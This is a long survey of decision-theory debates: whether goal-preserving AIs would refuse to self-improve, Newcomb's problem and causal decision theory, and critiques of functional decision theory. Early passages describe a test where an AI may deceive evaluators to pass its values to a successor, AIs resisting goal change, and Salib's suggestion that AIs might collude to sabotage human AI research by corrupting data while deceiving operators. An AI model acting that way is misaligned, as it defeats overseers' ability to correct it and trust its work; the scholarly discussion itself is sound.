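Experiments on this question are hard to interpret. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test item in which an AI designs its successor. The AI can align the successor with an official specification, which may mean losing its own preferences, or align the successor with its own values and deceive evaluators about having done so. A deferring AI would choose the specification and so pass on its deference. An AI with other goals might make the same choice because it objects to deceiving the evaluators. Choosing the specification therefore doesn't show that an AI is indifferent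 to whether its goals survive.

### Whether an AI would refuse to improve itself

If an AI wants to keep its goals, it may see a more capable successor as a threat. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* draws a hopeful conclusion from this:

1. It is hard to give a more intelligent agent the goals one intends.
2. An AI that improves itself faces this difficulty with its own successor.
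3. If it cannot guarantee that the successor will share its goals, it should not create it.
4. A misaligned AI that cannot solve the alignment problem will therefore not improve itself, which rules out a sudden rise in its capabilities.

Peter Salib, a law professor, develops the argument at length in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024, first circulated in 2023). He asks why an AI could not simply copy its goal into its successor. Suppose the goal counts only paperclips that the AI makes itself. A successor with a copy of this goal would count only its own paperclips, and the two would compete for metal.

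The AI might instead train its successor on the same measure of success. Salib replies that an agent can learn a goal that only correlated with success in training. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI for opening chests. Each chest needed a key, and there were always more chests than keys. When the developers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key. Similarly, a paperclip AI might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but the first AI would regard it as a failure.

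Salib recognises that some improvements are safer, such as running the same program on faster hardware. He thinks even these could change an AI's priorities, just as a human mind running at enormous speed might come to care about different things. A commenter on *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, however, would be very surprised if an AGI could find no way to increase its capabilities without affecting its goals.

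Salib argues that what an AI does depends on the order in which it acquires the abilities to improve itself, to see the risk in doing so, and to align its successors.

| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people, before allowing for likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High |
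| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks an AI will probably recognize the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and only later learn to align successors. He bases this order partly on human ability, since most people can understand the risk, few can advance machine learning, and nobody has solved alignment. His evidence about AI came from GPT-4, which could explain the risk but was not yet very good at machine learning research. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability if it is up to the AIs.

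The argument holds only if the AI both wants its present goals to survive and cannot ensure that a successor shares them.

| | It can secure its goals in a successor | It cannot |
|---|---|---|
| It wants its goals to survive | It can improve itself safely | It has a reason to hold back |
| It does not care whether they survive | It has no such reason | It has no such reason |

Only one of the four cases supports the conclusion. In *truepath's shortform*, the forum user truepath raises doubts about both conditions, because extending one's own abilities may be much easier to do safely than creating a new kind of mind, and some AIs may not care much whether their later selves share their goals. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* ("FOOM" is slang for a sudden rise in capability) defends the first condition. Standard arguments for AI risk assume that a highly intelligent agent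 will pursue some simple goal across the whole world, and such an agent would care what its successors pursue.

That defence works only against people who accept the assumption. One commenter imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise the intelligence in the universe, which would build a smarter successor even if the successor were going to destroy it. Salib accepts that the second condition can fail too. An AI that had solved alignment could improve itself without this risk, and might gladly let a perfectly aligned successor replace it. Solving alignment here means passing on the AI's own goals, which may be bad for people.

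Even when both conditions hold, the AI's reason to hold back is not conclusive. The forum post requires a guarantee that the AI's goals will carry over, but an agent that maximises expected utility needs only enough confidence that they will. In the earlier case, where working alone was worth 60, a sound successor 100 and a faulty one nothing, the confidence threshold was 60%. If rivals are likely to overtake the AI, so that staying as it is would be worth only 20, the threshold falls to 20%.

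Human developers face similar pressure, and many continue to build more capable AI although they understand the danger. Salib admits that an arms race could push AIs to do the same, but replies that they may cooperate better than people do, because there may be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. They might also cooperate to sabotage human research on more capable systems by corrupting data or adding bugs. He thinks this might save people from superintelligence, though it requires AIs already willing and able to deceive the people who run them.

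An AI that held back for Salib's reason would not modify itself, so it would satisfy the condition in *Why Reflective Stability is Important*. It might still want to improve itself, and would start as soon as it could trust a successor to keep its goals. Designers who relied on its restraint would therefore depend on the AI not learning how to preserve its goals in a successor, a problem they are also trying to solve.

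## The dispute over whether Newcomb's problem shows causal decision theory to be inconsistent

An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would rewrite itself if it expected the Predictor in Newcomb's problem to examine its code. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that CDT is inconsistent. Causal theorists can agree that the AI would rewrite itself and still deny that this makes CDT inconsistent.

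### The charge and the reply

Suppose again that the agent hears of the game at nine o'clock, the Predictor examines her at noon, and she faces the boxes at one. Yudkowsky's charge then runs as follows:

1. At nine, she would bind herself to taking only box B.
2. If she cannot bind herself, she takes both boxes at one.
3. In between, she learns nothing about what box B holds, and her utilities stay the same.
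4. One-boxers find the million 99% of the time, whether they made up their minds at nine or at one.
5. So she gives two answers to the same question, and only the time differs.

In a reply to a reader, Yudkowsky compared this to adding 2 + 2 and getting 4 in Dallas but 3 in Minneapolis. He pictured time as a four-dimensional crystal and argued that an agent with the same information and values at two points in it should decide the same way at both. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* describes the need for precommitments as "an expensive retreat to second-best".

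He does not think a causal AI can fix the fault by rewriting itself, because it would still take both boxes if the prediction came before the rewrite. In his view, the rewrite only lets the AI's self at one moment overrule its selves at all other times.

The causal theorist replies that steps 1 and 2 describe two different decisions. A person may pay to insure her house before a fire and refuse to pay the same premium the day after. She has not changed her mind about anything, because the premium buys something on the first day and nothing on the second. Similarly, binding herself at nine makes the Predictor likely to fill box B, while leaving $1,000 behind at one does not. CDT values the options like this:

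| What the agent compares | Advantage of the one-box option under CDT |
|---|---|
| At nine: binding herself to one box, or to both | $979,000 |
| At nine: taking one box at one o'clock, or both | −$1,000 |
| At one: taking one box, or both | −$1,000 |

The first figure, the difference between $990,000 and $11,000, concerns acts of binding, which affect the prediction. The other two figures both concern a single pair of acts, and they agree.

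Yudkowsky can answer that the insurance case is different. An insurer pays only people who bought a policy before the fire, so the outcome depends on when they decided. In Newcomb's problem, someone who decides at the last minute to take one box finds the million as often as someone who decided hours earlier. The causal theorist accepts this, but says that a late decision is correlated with the million and doesn't cause it. The two sides agree on all the numbers but disagree about whether "the outcome of taking one box" means what one-boxers receive or what taking one box causes.

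### "Why ain't you rich?"

Critics of CDT also argue from how much money each theory's followers end up with. As Meacham sets out the argument, if we expect people who follow one theory to end up richer than people who follow another, that is at first sight a reason to prefer the first theory. Causal and evidential theorists both expect evidential theorists to leave Newcomb's problem richer. Gibbard and Harper, who favour CDT, raise the objection themselves with the question "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

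Imagine that 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers have played, and that the Predictor was right about exactly 99% of each group. Their average winnings depend on how we sort them:

| Players | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| All | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Those whose box B was full | $1,000,000 (990 people) | $1,001,000 (10 people) |
| Those whose box B was empty | $0 (10 people) | $1,000 (990 people) |

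The critic points to the first row, and the causal theorist to the other two, where people who took both boxes did better than people who took one and whose boxes had the same contents. An agent who thinks her choice cannot affect the contents will compare herself with people whose boxes had the same contents as hers.

Gibbard and Harper answered that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays handsomely for predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded." Meacham grants that this lets causal theorists explain consistently why they are poor. They regard the money as part of the background situation, which has no bearing on whether an act is rational. But he does not find the reply satisfying, and an evidential theorist who thinks one-boxing is rational has no reason to accept it.

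Yudkowsky answers that the Predictor responds only to the decision, not to the theory or reasoning behind it. A causal agent could have had the million by being disposed, for whatever reason, to take one box.

This refutes the complaint that the game singles out causal theorists. It is a weaker reply to Gibbard and Harper, because they can say that taking one box is irrational however one arrives at that choice. On their view, the Predictor pays people for choosing the worse of two acts. The two sides disagree about whether taking one box is the worse act, so neither answer should persuade anyone who has already taken a side.

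Causal theorists can also appeal to the Binding Principle in their defence, because a causal agent who can bind herself at nine does not end up poor. Meacham raises general objections to the principle, and it also fails to cover the version in which the Predictor acts before the agent is born. By the time she can bind herself, she can no longer influence what is in the box, so she keeps her rule, takes both boxes and leaves with about $1,000.

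### Six verdicts on the causal agent

Whether causal decision theory counts as inconsistent also depends on when the prediction is made. The table applies six definitions to a causal agent in two versions of Newcomb's problem. The results apply only to this problem, since a decision rule that meets a definition here may not meet it in other problems.

| Definition | The Predictor will act at noon, and it is now nine | The Predictor acted before her birth |
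|---|---|---|
| No preference reversal | Passes | Passes |
| Time-invariance by outcome | Fails, if early and late one-boxers count as getting the same outcome | Passes |
| Reflective consistency (2010) | Fails | Passes |
| Meacham's self-recommendation | Fails, unless we test only agents who can bind themselves | Passes |
| Pettigrew's test | Does not apply | Does not apply as stated; passes if causal independence is enough |
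| Ratifiability | Does not judge the rule; binding oneself to one box is ratifiable | Does not judge the rule; taking both boxes is ratifiable |

A preference reversal requires two times at which the agent ranks the same options. As Schwarz remarks, standard decision theory studies one-shot decisions, and Newcomb's problem in its usual form has only one choice. If we ask the causal agent at nine o'clock to rank the acts available at one o'clock, she already puts two-boxing $1,000 ahead, and she still does at one o'clock. She also meets Arntzenius's (2007) requirement about regret, which he calls "Piaf's maxim", largely because her ranking does not change.

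Yudkowsky's condition of time-invariance concerns what she would pay to bind herself. At nine, she would pay up to $979,000, so she fails the condition if the problem is time-invariant. A causal theorist who holds that early and late decisions have different outcomes will say that the problem is not time-invariant, so the condition does not apply. If the Predictor acted before her birth, she would refuse at every age to pay even a cent to bind herself, and the conflict would never arise.

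The 2010 test gives the same results but compares algorithms. At nine, the patched rule, which takes only box B in this problem, is worth $979,000 more to her than plain CDT. If the Predictor acted before her birth, adopting the patch at any point in her life would cost her $1,000. She also has no reason to wish she had always had it, because according to CDT her rule never influenced the box.

In an intermediate case, the Predictor examines her at noon but she first hears of the game at one. She doesn't want to change her rule from now on, since that would cost her $1,000. But she can still wish she had been using the patched rule at noon, because the Predictor would then probably have filled the box. Yudkowsky's definition leaves it unclear whether such a wish about the past counts.

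To apply Meacham's test, we rank strategies by their causal expected utility from her perspective at nine. Assuming, as before, that the Predictor finds out which strategy she has adopted, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and the strategy that followers of CDT carry out is worth $11,000. If the prediction was made before her birth, the CDT strategy is $1,000 better than one-boxing from every perspective she can occupy, whether or not she can bind herself.

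Pettigrew's theorem requires that the state of the world be independent of the option the agent takes. At nine, this condition fails on any reading of independence, because her instructions could influence the Predictor. If the Predictor acted before her birth, the contents of the box are causally independent of her choice but still correlated with it. If causal independence is enough, we can value each set of instructions using her unconditional credence that the box is full, and CDT selects the best option by that measure in every problem. CDT then passes by the same argument as expected utility theory.

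Ratifiability applies to options, not to rules. Taking both boxes at one o'clock is ratifiable, as before. At nine o'clock, an agent who has decided to commit to taking one box values that commitment at $990,000 and a commitment to taking both at $11,000. She can therefore ratify committing to one box in the morning and, if she never made that commitment, ratify taking both in the afternoon.

CDT therefore fails three of the six tests before the prediction is made, and none if the Predictor acted before the agent was born. But Yudkowsky thinks taking both boxes is wrong even in the second case, as he explained in 2009.

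### Fisher's dispositions and the 2009 exchange

The reader, Tim Tyler, commented under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that he had found *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Justin Fisher, after searching the literature for fifteen minutes. He did not know whether it exactly matched Yudkowsky's conclusions, but thought it had much the same motivation and many of the same results.

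Fisher starts from David Gauthier's work of the 1980s, in which he finds important problems, and offers a more defensible version. A disposition here is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The theory judges an act in roughly three steps:

1. Find the "critical point", which is the last time before the choice when the agent would naturally have had a chance to shape her dispositions.
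2. Ask which disposition it would have been best for her to have from then on.
3. The rational act is the one that this disposition leads to.

In Newcomb's problem, Fisher puts the critical point before the visit to the predictor. The best disposition to have at that point is to take one box, so Fisher's theory counts one-boxing as rational. The theory also permits smoking in the standard medical case, which has the same structure as the chewing gum case.

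Fisher doesn't rest his case on these verdicts, because he thinks arguments from intuition give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues instead that we should look at what people actually use the notion of rationality for, and that his theory serves those purposes better.

Yudkowsky, crediting the AI researcher Gary Drescher, objected that the critical point can come too late. Suppose Omega, the perfect predictor in these stories, took a snapshot of the universe a billion years ago and used it to predict what the agent will do. The agent then has no opportunity to shape her dispositions before the prediction. If she uses CDT to choose the best disposition at any later point, she will choose two-boxing, yet someone who takes one box "can still expect a better outcome."

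He also asked why Fisher stopped at dispositions, when one could go on to assess dispositions to choose dispositions, and so on. Choosing a disposition seemed to him much like precommitment, since it lets one standpoint override the others without making them agree. He suggested defining reflective consistency as a "fixed point" of such steps. On this definition, an agent is reflectively consistent if a chance to precommit, or to choose her dispositions, would change nothing about how she decides. TDT was meant to choose well without first having to precommit or choose a disposition. He admitted that it did so only in simple cases, though he thought these made up 95% of the published problems of this kind.

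The fixed-point definition does not help Yudkowsky argue against CDT in Drescher's case, where the prediction is made before the agent is born. A causal agent there would not use a chance to precommit and would choose the disposition to take both boxes, so CDT is already a fixed point. Yudkowsky's objection is that causal agents expect to get less than one-boxers do.

Tyler replied that Fisher had covered the objection by requiring the critical point to come before anything determines the contents of the opaque box. If the snapshot was taken before the agent's birth, Tyler would move the critical point back far enough to meet that requirement, to the beginning of time if necessary. He held that the universe before her birth had tendencies that led to her own. He also thought that a disposition to have a disposition was just another disposition, so there was no regress to worry about.

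Fisher's critical point is supposed to be a natural opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions, and it is also supposed to come before the box is filled. If the prediction is made before the agent exists, moving the point back meets the second condition but not the first, unless we count her makers or the early universe as having the opportunity. Another commenter complained more generally that the theory gives only informal guidance on how to select the point and so does not yet produce decisions. Tyler saw this as an advantage for an agent with limited resources, because it can ignore most of the universe, whereas an agent using TDT has to search everywhere for computations that resemble its own.

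Later in the argument, Yudkowsky said that many people had already called for a theory on which an agent takes one box and also smokes, and that many had recommended precommitment. His aim was the harder task of stating such a theory with some formal precision and without precommitment. On this account, he and Fisher were largely working on different tasks, since Fisher wanted to say which acts deserve to be called rational and Yudkowsky wanted a procedure that a machine could run.

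### Desire Reflection in the same thread

Tyler also brought up Arntzenius's paper on regret. He thought it had given the name "desire reflection" to what Yudkowsky called consistency under reflection. Someone, probably Yudkowsky since Tyler was addressing him, replied more carefully that violating Desire Reflection is sufficient for violating dynamic consistency, and that violating dynamic consistency is sufficient for violating reflective consistency, but that neither condition is necessary.

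Tyler's identification is mistaken, as the causal agent at nine o'clock shows. The value she puts on her acts will not shift predictably as she learns more about the boxes, so Arntzenius's objection does not apply to her, yet she would still pay $979,000 for a different rule. Her case also shows, as the answer claims, that reflective inconsistency does not require a violation of Desire Reflection.

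The two claims of sufficiency are less secure. Mary violates Desire Reflection in the lottery case, where Schwarz estimates that not buying a ticket is worth close to $0 to her now, but that she expects it to be worth around $500 to her later. She has no further choice to make, though, so she can't depart from any plan, and she is dynamically inconsistent only if the term also covers preferences about past acts. The other claim, that dynamic inconsistency suffices for reflective inconsistency, fails for the naive chooser, who doesn't foresee her reversal and so doesn't want a different rule.

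### What disappears once the words are fixed

Chalmers's method requires the two sides to give up the words "inconsistent", "regret" and "irrational". They can then agree that the agent would pay up to $979,000 at nine o'clock to become a one-boxer, and that one-boxers generally leave richer. They can also agree that taking both boxes at one o'clock yields $1,000 more than taking only one when the contents are the same, and that no news about the boxes would change her ranking of the two acts. After that, they have nothing substantive left to dispute about whether CDT is dynamically inconsistent in Newcomb's problem. It is consistent in the sense that concerns preference reversal, but inconsistent in Yudkowsky's sense if we read outcomes as he does.

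Some of the argument about whether Yudkowsky and his followers have a rival to CDT may also be verbal. According to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, the same results follow if we attribute these verdicts to something like "cooperating with your past self" instead of to a decision theory. But someone can still ask why an agent in front of two boxes should cooperate with her past self at a cost of $1,000. The proposal is also harder to apply when the Predictor acted before her birth, because no past self of hers stood to gain from the cooperation.

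One remaining disagreement is about what box B would contain if the agent were to take only that box at one o'clock. The causal theorist says that the contents would be whatever they are now. Under TDT, the agent's choice determines the result of a computation that the Predictor has also worked out, so the box would contain the million. In the 2010 discussion *desirable dispositions and rational actions*, a participant described Yudkowsky's theory as more or less CDT with a different account of such counterfactuals. One could therefore call both theories "causal" and use subscripts to distinguish them, but the two sides would still disagree about what the box would contain.

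In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky gives an argument that does not mention winnings. In the causal diagrams of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, one evaluates an act by cutting it off from its causes and leaving everything else in place. Yudkowsky objects that, read literally, this makes a two-boxer think that box B is as likely to be full for her as for anyone else, which is a poor prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares later diagnosed CDT's fault under the heading "Impossible Interventions". Yudkowsky's objection works against an agent who uses the cut diagram to predict what she will find. A causal agent can avoid this mistake by using the cut diagram only to compare her acts and making her predictions separately. If she is sure that she will take both boxes, she accurately expects box B to be empty and her winnings to be about $11,000 on average.

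### Whether regret about a rule counts against an act

The other surviving disagreement concerns the step from a rule to an act. We can state the argument against two-boxing without the disputed words:

1. At nine, the agent would pay a great deal, by her own measure, to be rid of her rule.
2. If a rule has this feature in a certain problem, its user should not do what it tells her to do in that problem.
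3. So she should not take both boxes at one.

Causal theorists can accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. They can even concede that a maximally rational agent would have turned herself into a one-boxer before the game, if she had the chance. They can still say that an agent who did not prepare does best to take both boxes once she faces them, and that any failure on her part happened earlier.

A story in the 2010 discussion supports them. Joe is disposed to ignore threats, which serves him well because people who foresee this do not threaten him. Then an unexpected mental glitch makes someone threaten him anyway, and Joe ignores the threat. Having the disposition was good for him, but acting on it now may be a terrible idea. A participant replied that Joe could have had a better disposition, to ignore threats unless they plainly result from an accident.

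This reply works for Joe because his exception would not encourage anyone to threaten him deliberately. A similar exception would not work for the one-boxer. The Predictor has always acted by the time she chooses, so if she makes an exception for that case, she will always take both boxes, and the Predictor will leave box B empty. Refining the disposition therefore does not remove the conflict in Newcomb's problem, where the rule that CDT rates best to have at nine prescribes the act that it rates worse at one.

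Defenders of premise 2 need to explain why the rule's merits at nine should govern the act at one. Gauthier and McClennen offer general reasons for keeping to a good plan, but these don't apply to a causal agent who never planned to take one box. Yudkowsky's reason cannot be the regret itself, because he also recommends one-boxing when the snapshot is a billion years old. Premise 1 is false in that case, since the causal agent would never have paid to change her rule. If his verdict is right in both versions, the grounds for it must be present in both. In both versions, one-boxers can expect $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, but causal theorists accept those figures and still take both boxes.

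## The dispute over whether a correct theory of rational choice must recommend itself

Causal theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer in Newcomb's problem and still take both boxes, so an argument from winnings will not persuade them. Pettigrew argues, without appealing to winnings, that a theory of rational choice cannot be true if it is self-undermining, meaning that it forbids its own use.

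### The argument from correctness

Call a theory correct if it permits exactly those options that are rationally permissible. Pettigrew then reasons as follows:

1. If a theory is correct, whatever it forbids is impermissible.
2. A self-undermining theory forbids its own use.
3. So if a self-undermining theory were correct, it would be impermissible to use it.
4. It cannot be impermissible to use a correct theory of rational choice.
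5. So no self-undermining theory is correct.

The first two premises are true by definition, so the argument depends on premise 4. Pettigrew considers one exception, in which a theory gives the right answers but is so complicated that nobody could work them out, and people might do better with a rough substitute. He excludes this case by assuming that anyone who uses a theory will pick an option that it permits. Pettigrew and colleagues also assume that using the theory takes no resources and never goes wrong.

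Risk-weighted theory fails Pettigrew's test, but a defender might say that the theory covers only ordinary choices, not choices between ways of choosing. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that its proponents present it as universal. They add that for every choice between instructions to a stockbroker, there is an ordinary choice between investments with the same probabilities and payoffs, and a theory that considers only probabilities and payoffs must treat the two alike.

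The defender might instead give up conditionalization. An investor's credence that a company will go bankrupt could then change when she learns that its shares are on offer, even if the offer is no evidence about the company. With the right change, her later choice would match the instructions she preferred earlier. Pettigrew and colleagues grant that this would work but consider giving up conditionalization a serious drawback.

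A third defence is that the theory undermines itself only for people with peculiar beliefs about the choices they will face. Pettigrew and colleagues compare this with a familiar reply to Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that guarantees her a loss. The reply is that she may never meet a bookmaker who offers them. The usual answer is that the bets reveal an inconsistency she has anyway, and one could say the same of a self-undermining theory. But Pettigrew has argued that the mere existence of such bets does not prove irrationality, so he and his colleagues look for failures across a wider range of beliefs.

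A rule can even pass up a certain gain and still do well by its own standard. Pettigrew (2025), in *Lecture 4*, of his Locke Lectures, describes a very risk-averse agent with the risk function r(p) = p³. A tennis player is equally likely to win or lose, and each bet on the match gains the agent £2 or loses her £1. There is a 50% chance that she will be offered one bet on each result, so that taking both would earn her £1 for certain. Otherwise she will be offered two bets on the player winning. If utility equals pounds, a single bet is worth

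−1 + (1/2)³ × 3 = −0.625

to her, so she declines every bet. A strategy of taking every bet would give her a 50% chance of gaining £1, a 25% chance of gaining £4 and a 25% chance of losing £2. By her rule it is worth

−2 + (3/4)³ × 3 + (1/4)³ × 3 ≈ −0.69

while declining everything is worth 0. She therefore approves of declining, even though it sometimes costs her a certain pound.

### Rational irrationality

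Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a case that tests premise 4. A robber demands that a man open his safe and threatens to kill his children one by one if he refuses. The man expects that even if he complies, the robber will kill the whole family to avoid being identified. He takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber gains nothing by carrying them out.

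Parfit calls this rational irrationality. On almost any theory that gives weight to the children's lives, the man ought to stop deciding rationally until the robber leaves. Parfit also calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that people should make themselves believe some other theory. He argues that a theory of rationality can be self-effacing and still be true.

If premise 4 applied to the robbery, it would rule out every theory that recommends the drug. Pettigrew and colleagues avoid this result by claiming only that a correct theory should not produce such conflicts when a person's way of choosing has no causal or evidential effect on the problems she will face or the value of her options. This condition excludes the robbery, because the robber responds to the man's state of mind, and it also excludes problems involving the Predictor.

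The limited argument therefore applies to risk-weighted theory but does not show that CDT is wrong about Newcomb's problem. Pettigrew's lecture leaves open whether every theory undermines itself when the state of the world depends on what the agent does. If every theory does, an unlimited version of premise 4 would imply that no theory is correct in those cases.

Even the limited premise needs support, because "using a theory" can refer to different acts. The investor with Allais preferences would choose the risky investment if offered the choice, but in one of the situations described earlier, her theory forbids her to instruct her stockbroker to choose it. Choosing and instructing are different acts, performed at different times and with different information, so a theory can forbid one and require the other without contradicting itself. Her defender can accept step 3 if it means only that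 she should not give the instruction.

Pettigrew and colleagues say that she still faces a dilemma, since she must do either what her theory would have had her arrange beforehand or what it demands now. This is an objection to her theory, but a resolute chooser would answer that she should follow the earlier advice, and a time-slice theorist would answer that she should follow the later advice.

The philosopher Samuel Fullhart rejects the general assumption behind such arguments. Many philosophers think there is sufficient reason to reject a normative theory if it tells people to respond in ways that produce avoidable bad outcomes, as judged by the theory's own aims. Fullhart argues that such a theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism.

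### A criterion of rightness and a decision procedure

Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method of choosing acts. A utilitarian may hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, but advise people to follow simple rules because they calculate happiness badly. The same distinction divides CDT into two things:

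- R_CDT is a criterion. It states that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- P_CDT is a procedure. An agent who follows it takes only actions that are rational according to R_CDT.

Adopting a procedure is itself something an agent can do, so R_CDT applies to it, and before the prediction it counts adopting P_CDT as a bad choice. A believer in R_CDT can therefore accept all of the following:

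- An AI that runs P_CDT should rewrite itself before the Predictor examines it.
- A designer who expects her AI to meet predictors should not give it P_CDT.
- A person who can take a pill to become a one-boxer before the prediction should take it.

These claims about the effects of rewriting or building agents and of taking pills follow from R_CDT, and none of them implies that it is false. R_CDT still counts two-boxing as rational for anyone who reaches the boxes, and it allows that someone can rationally create an agent that will sometimes act irrationally. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has said that most causal theorists would agree that they should stop doing what is right if they had the power to. Some people who favour CDT also say they would not build an AI that always acts on it.

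Among other replies, researchers who work on functional decision theory (FDT) say that they too are looking for a criterion of rational choice. They use FDT to assess what an agent does in response to her situation, so she could satisfy it without following any particular series of mental steps.

They also deny that the causal agent resembles the utilitarian who follows simple rules. The utilitarian follows the rules because they serve her criterion, but a causal agent who rewrites herself must stop applying CDT altogether. This difference matters less than it seems, because R_CDT can still be the correct account of which of the agent's acts are rational after she stops running P_CDT, just as utilitarianism can be true even if nobody calculates happiness.

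The last of these replies is that the rule CDT would choose for its successor is arbitrary, because it treats correlations differently depending on whether they arose before or after the rewrite. A believer in R_CDT can grant that the rule is inelegant, since she recommends it for its effects and not as an account of rationality. Still, some people who accept the distinction between criteria and procedures see R_CDT's self-effacement as some evidence against it. They have to weigh this evidence against the intuition that nobody should knowingly make things worse.

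### Gauthier's dispositions and Greene's experiments

David Gauthier explicitly inferred the rationality of acts from the rationality of procedures in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). According to Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), Gauthier counted a disposition as rational if no alternative would lead its holder to choices with higher expected utility. He then claimed that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it later.

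Greene points out that Gauthier did not say when to assess the disposition, although the better plan in Newcomb's problem changes once the Predictor has acted. Gauthier later weakened the claim. In his 1993 version, a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it.

Under this weaker principle, Parfit's stranded traveller should still pay the driver, since paying is better than remaining in the desert. But suppose a woman tries to deter thieves by threatening to sue them at ruinous cost to herself, and someone robs her anyway. Under the 1986 view, she should sue if she could expect to gain by making the threat. Under the 1993 view, she should not, because she would have been better off never making it. Counterfactual mugging resembles the failed threat because, after tails, an agent who pays Omega is $100 worse off than if she had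 never planned to pay.

Greene defends the link between rationality and success in another way, comparing a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests drugs. An experimenter varies one thing, holds fixed whatever it does not affect, and observes the results. In Newcomb's problem, she could vary either of two things:

- She can vary acts. Her experiment then starts at the moment of choice, with the contents of the boxes already fixed, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more.
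- She can vary decision theories. Her experiment then starts when an agent could adopt a theory, before the prediction. Theories that recommend one-boxing tend to earn a million dollars, and theories that recommend two-boxing a thousand.

Both experiments measure causal effects, so Greene concludes that the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what to vary, not about whether expected utility should be causal or evidential. He favours testing decision theories rather than acts, because he thinks it odd to count people's rationality as an obstacle to their goals, alongside false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck. In his view, people who prefer to test acts should accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem, without adding that the Predictor rewards irrationality.

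For these tests, Greene assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think. Greene also excludes rewards and punishments for holding a particular theory, so the possibility that a demon might kill everyone who uses CDT does not count against it. This exclusion resembles Yudkowsky's restriction to decision-determined problems. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every remaining case.

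Greene also mentions a third thing one could test, the "agent generator", his term for whatever produced the agent. If the Predictor acted before the agent was born, an experiment could still compare agent generators, but Greene says it would not measure the rationality of the agents they produce. His approach therefore does not support one-boxing in the version where Omega took its snapshot a billion years ago, although Yudkowsky recommends one-boxing there.

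Greene also finds a difficulty in the causal form of Meacham's cohesive theory, which ranks strategies by the credences an agent had before she received any evidence. Suppose that the Predictor is nearly perfect and makes its prediction at noon on a certain day. Without evidence, the agent doesn't know whether it is before or after noon. If q is her credence that it is before, one-boxing is the better strategy only if

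q × 999,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000

or q is above 0.001. It is hard to say what q should be for someone with no evidence at all. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem, because it considers what follows from the output of a decision function and not when the agent is choosing.

Greene measures success by comparing average payoffs. Taking every bet on the tennis match earns an average of £1, and declining them all earns nothing, so by this measure the risk-averse agent decides badly. She can object that the average ignores her aversion to risk. Pettigrew avoids this objection by judging each theory by its own measure.

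### Two critiques of functional decision theory

In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill gave a much-discussed counterexample to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but holds a bomb that will kill the agent. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right-hand box. She would have put no bomb there if she had expected the agent to take the left-hand box. The predictor makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note explaining all this.

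FDT recommends taking the left box, which contains the bomb. As a policy, going left carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of death, while going right almost always costs $100. Going left is therefore better unless the agent would give up more than $10²⁶ to avoid dying. But she has read the note and can see the bomb, so she knows what will happen if she takes either box. MacAskill appeals to the principle that someone who knows exactly what each option will lead to should choose the one with the best outcome.

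Abram Demski replied that the agent is like a gambler who complains after losing a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one. As the problem is described, almost everyone who would go left finds no bomb. Demski holds that anyone who states a decision problem should also say how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. His argument shows that going left is a good policy, but MacAskill's objection concerns the person who has read the note. Demski has to explain why she should care about the cases she now knows she is not in.

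MacAskill also suspected that defenders of FDT were often looking for the best decision procedure. If so, he thought it odd to present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT, which assess acts directly. He also doubted that there is always a fact about which function a physical process computes. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly where ours does not. If the sign means the same there as here, the two compute different functions. If it means the opposite, they compute the same function in different notation. FDT requires an answer in such cases, because its recommendations depend on which other processes share the agent's decision function.

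Wolfgang Schwarz had raised related objections in a 2018 blog post. In one of his cases, a woman will be ruined unless she pays a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz objects that the blackmail has already happened. Among people who face the threat, those who pay do better than those who refuse and are ruined. A defender of FDT would also count the people who are never threatened because they would refuse.

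In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although he already exists and having them will make him miserable. A defender might call this problem unfair, because his existence depends on his father's choice, not his own. Schwarz also criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for neglecting earlier work by Gauthier and Justin Fisher.

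### What the parties disagree about

The positions differ in what they assess first and in how they get from there to a verdict on an act:

| Position | What it judges first | How it reaches a verdict on an act |
|---|---|---|
| CDT as a criterion | Acts | Directly |
| Pettigrew's test | Theories, each by its own measure | It reaches none, since it only rules theories out |
| Gauthier in 1986 | Dispositions | A rational disposition makes the act rational |
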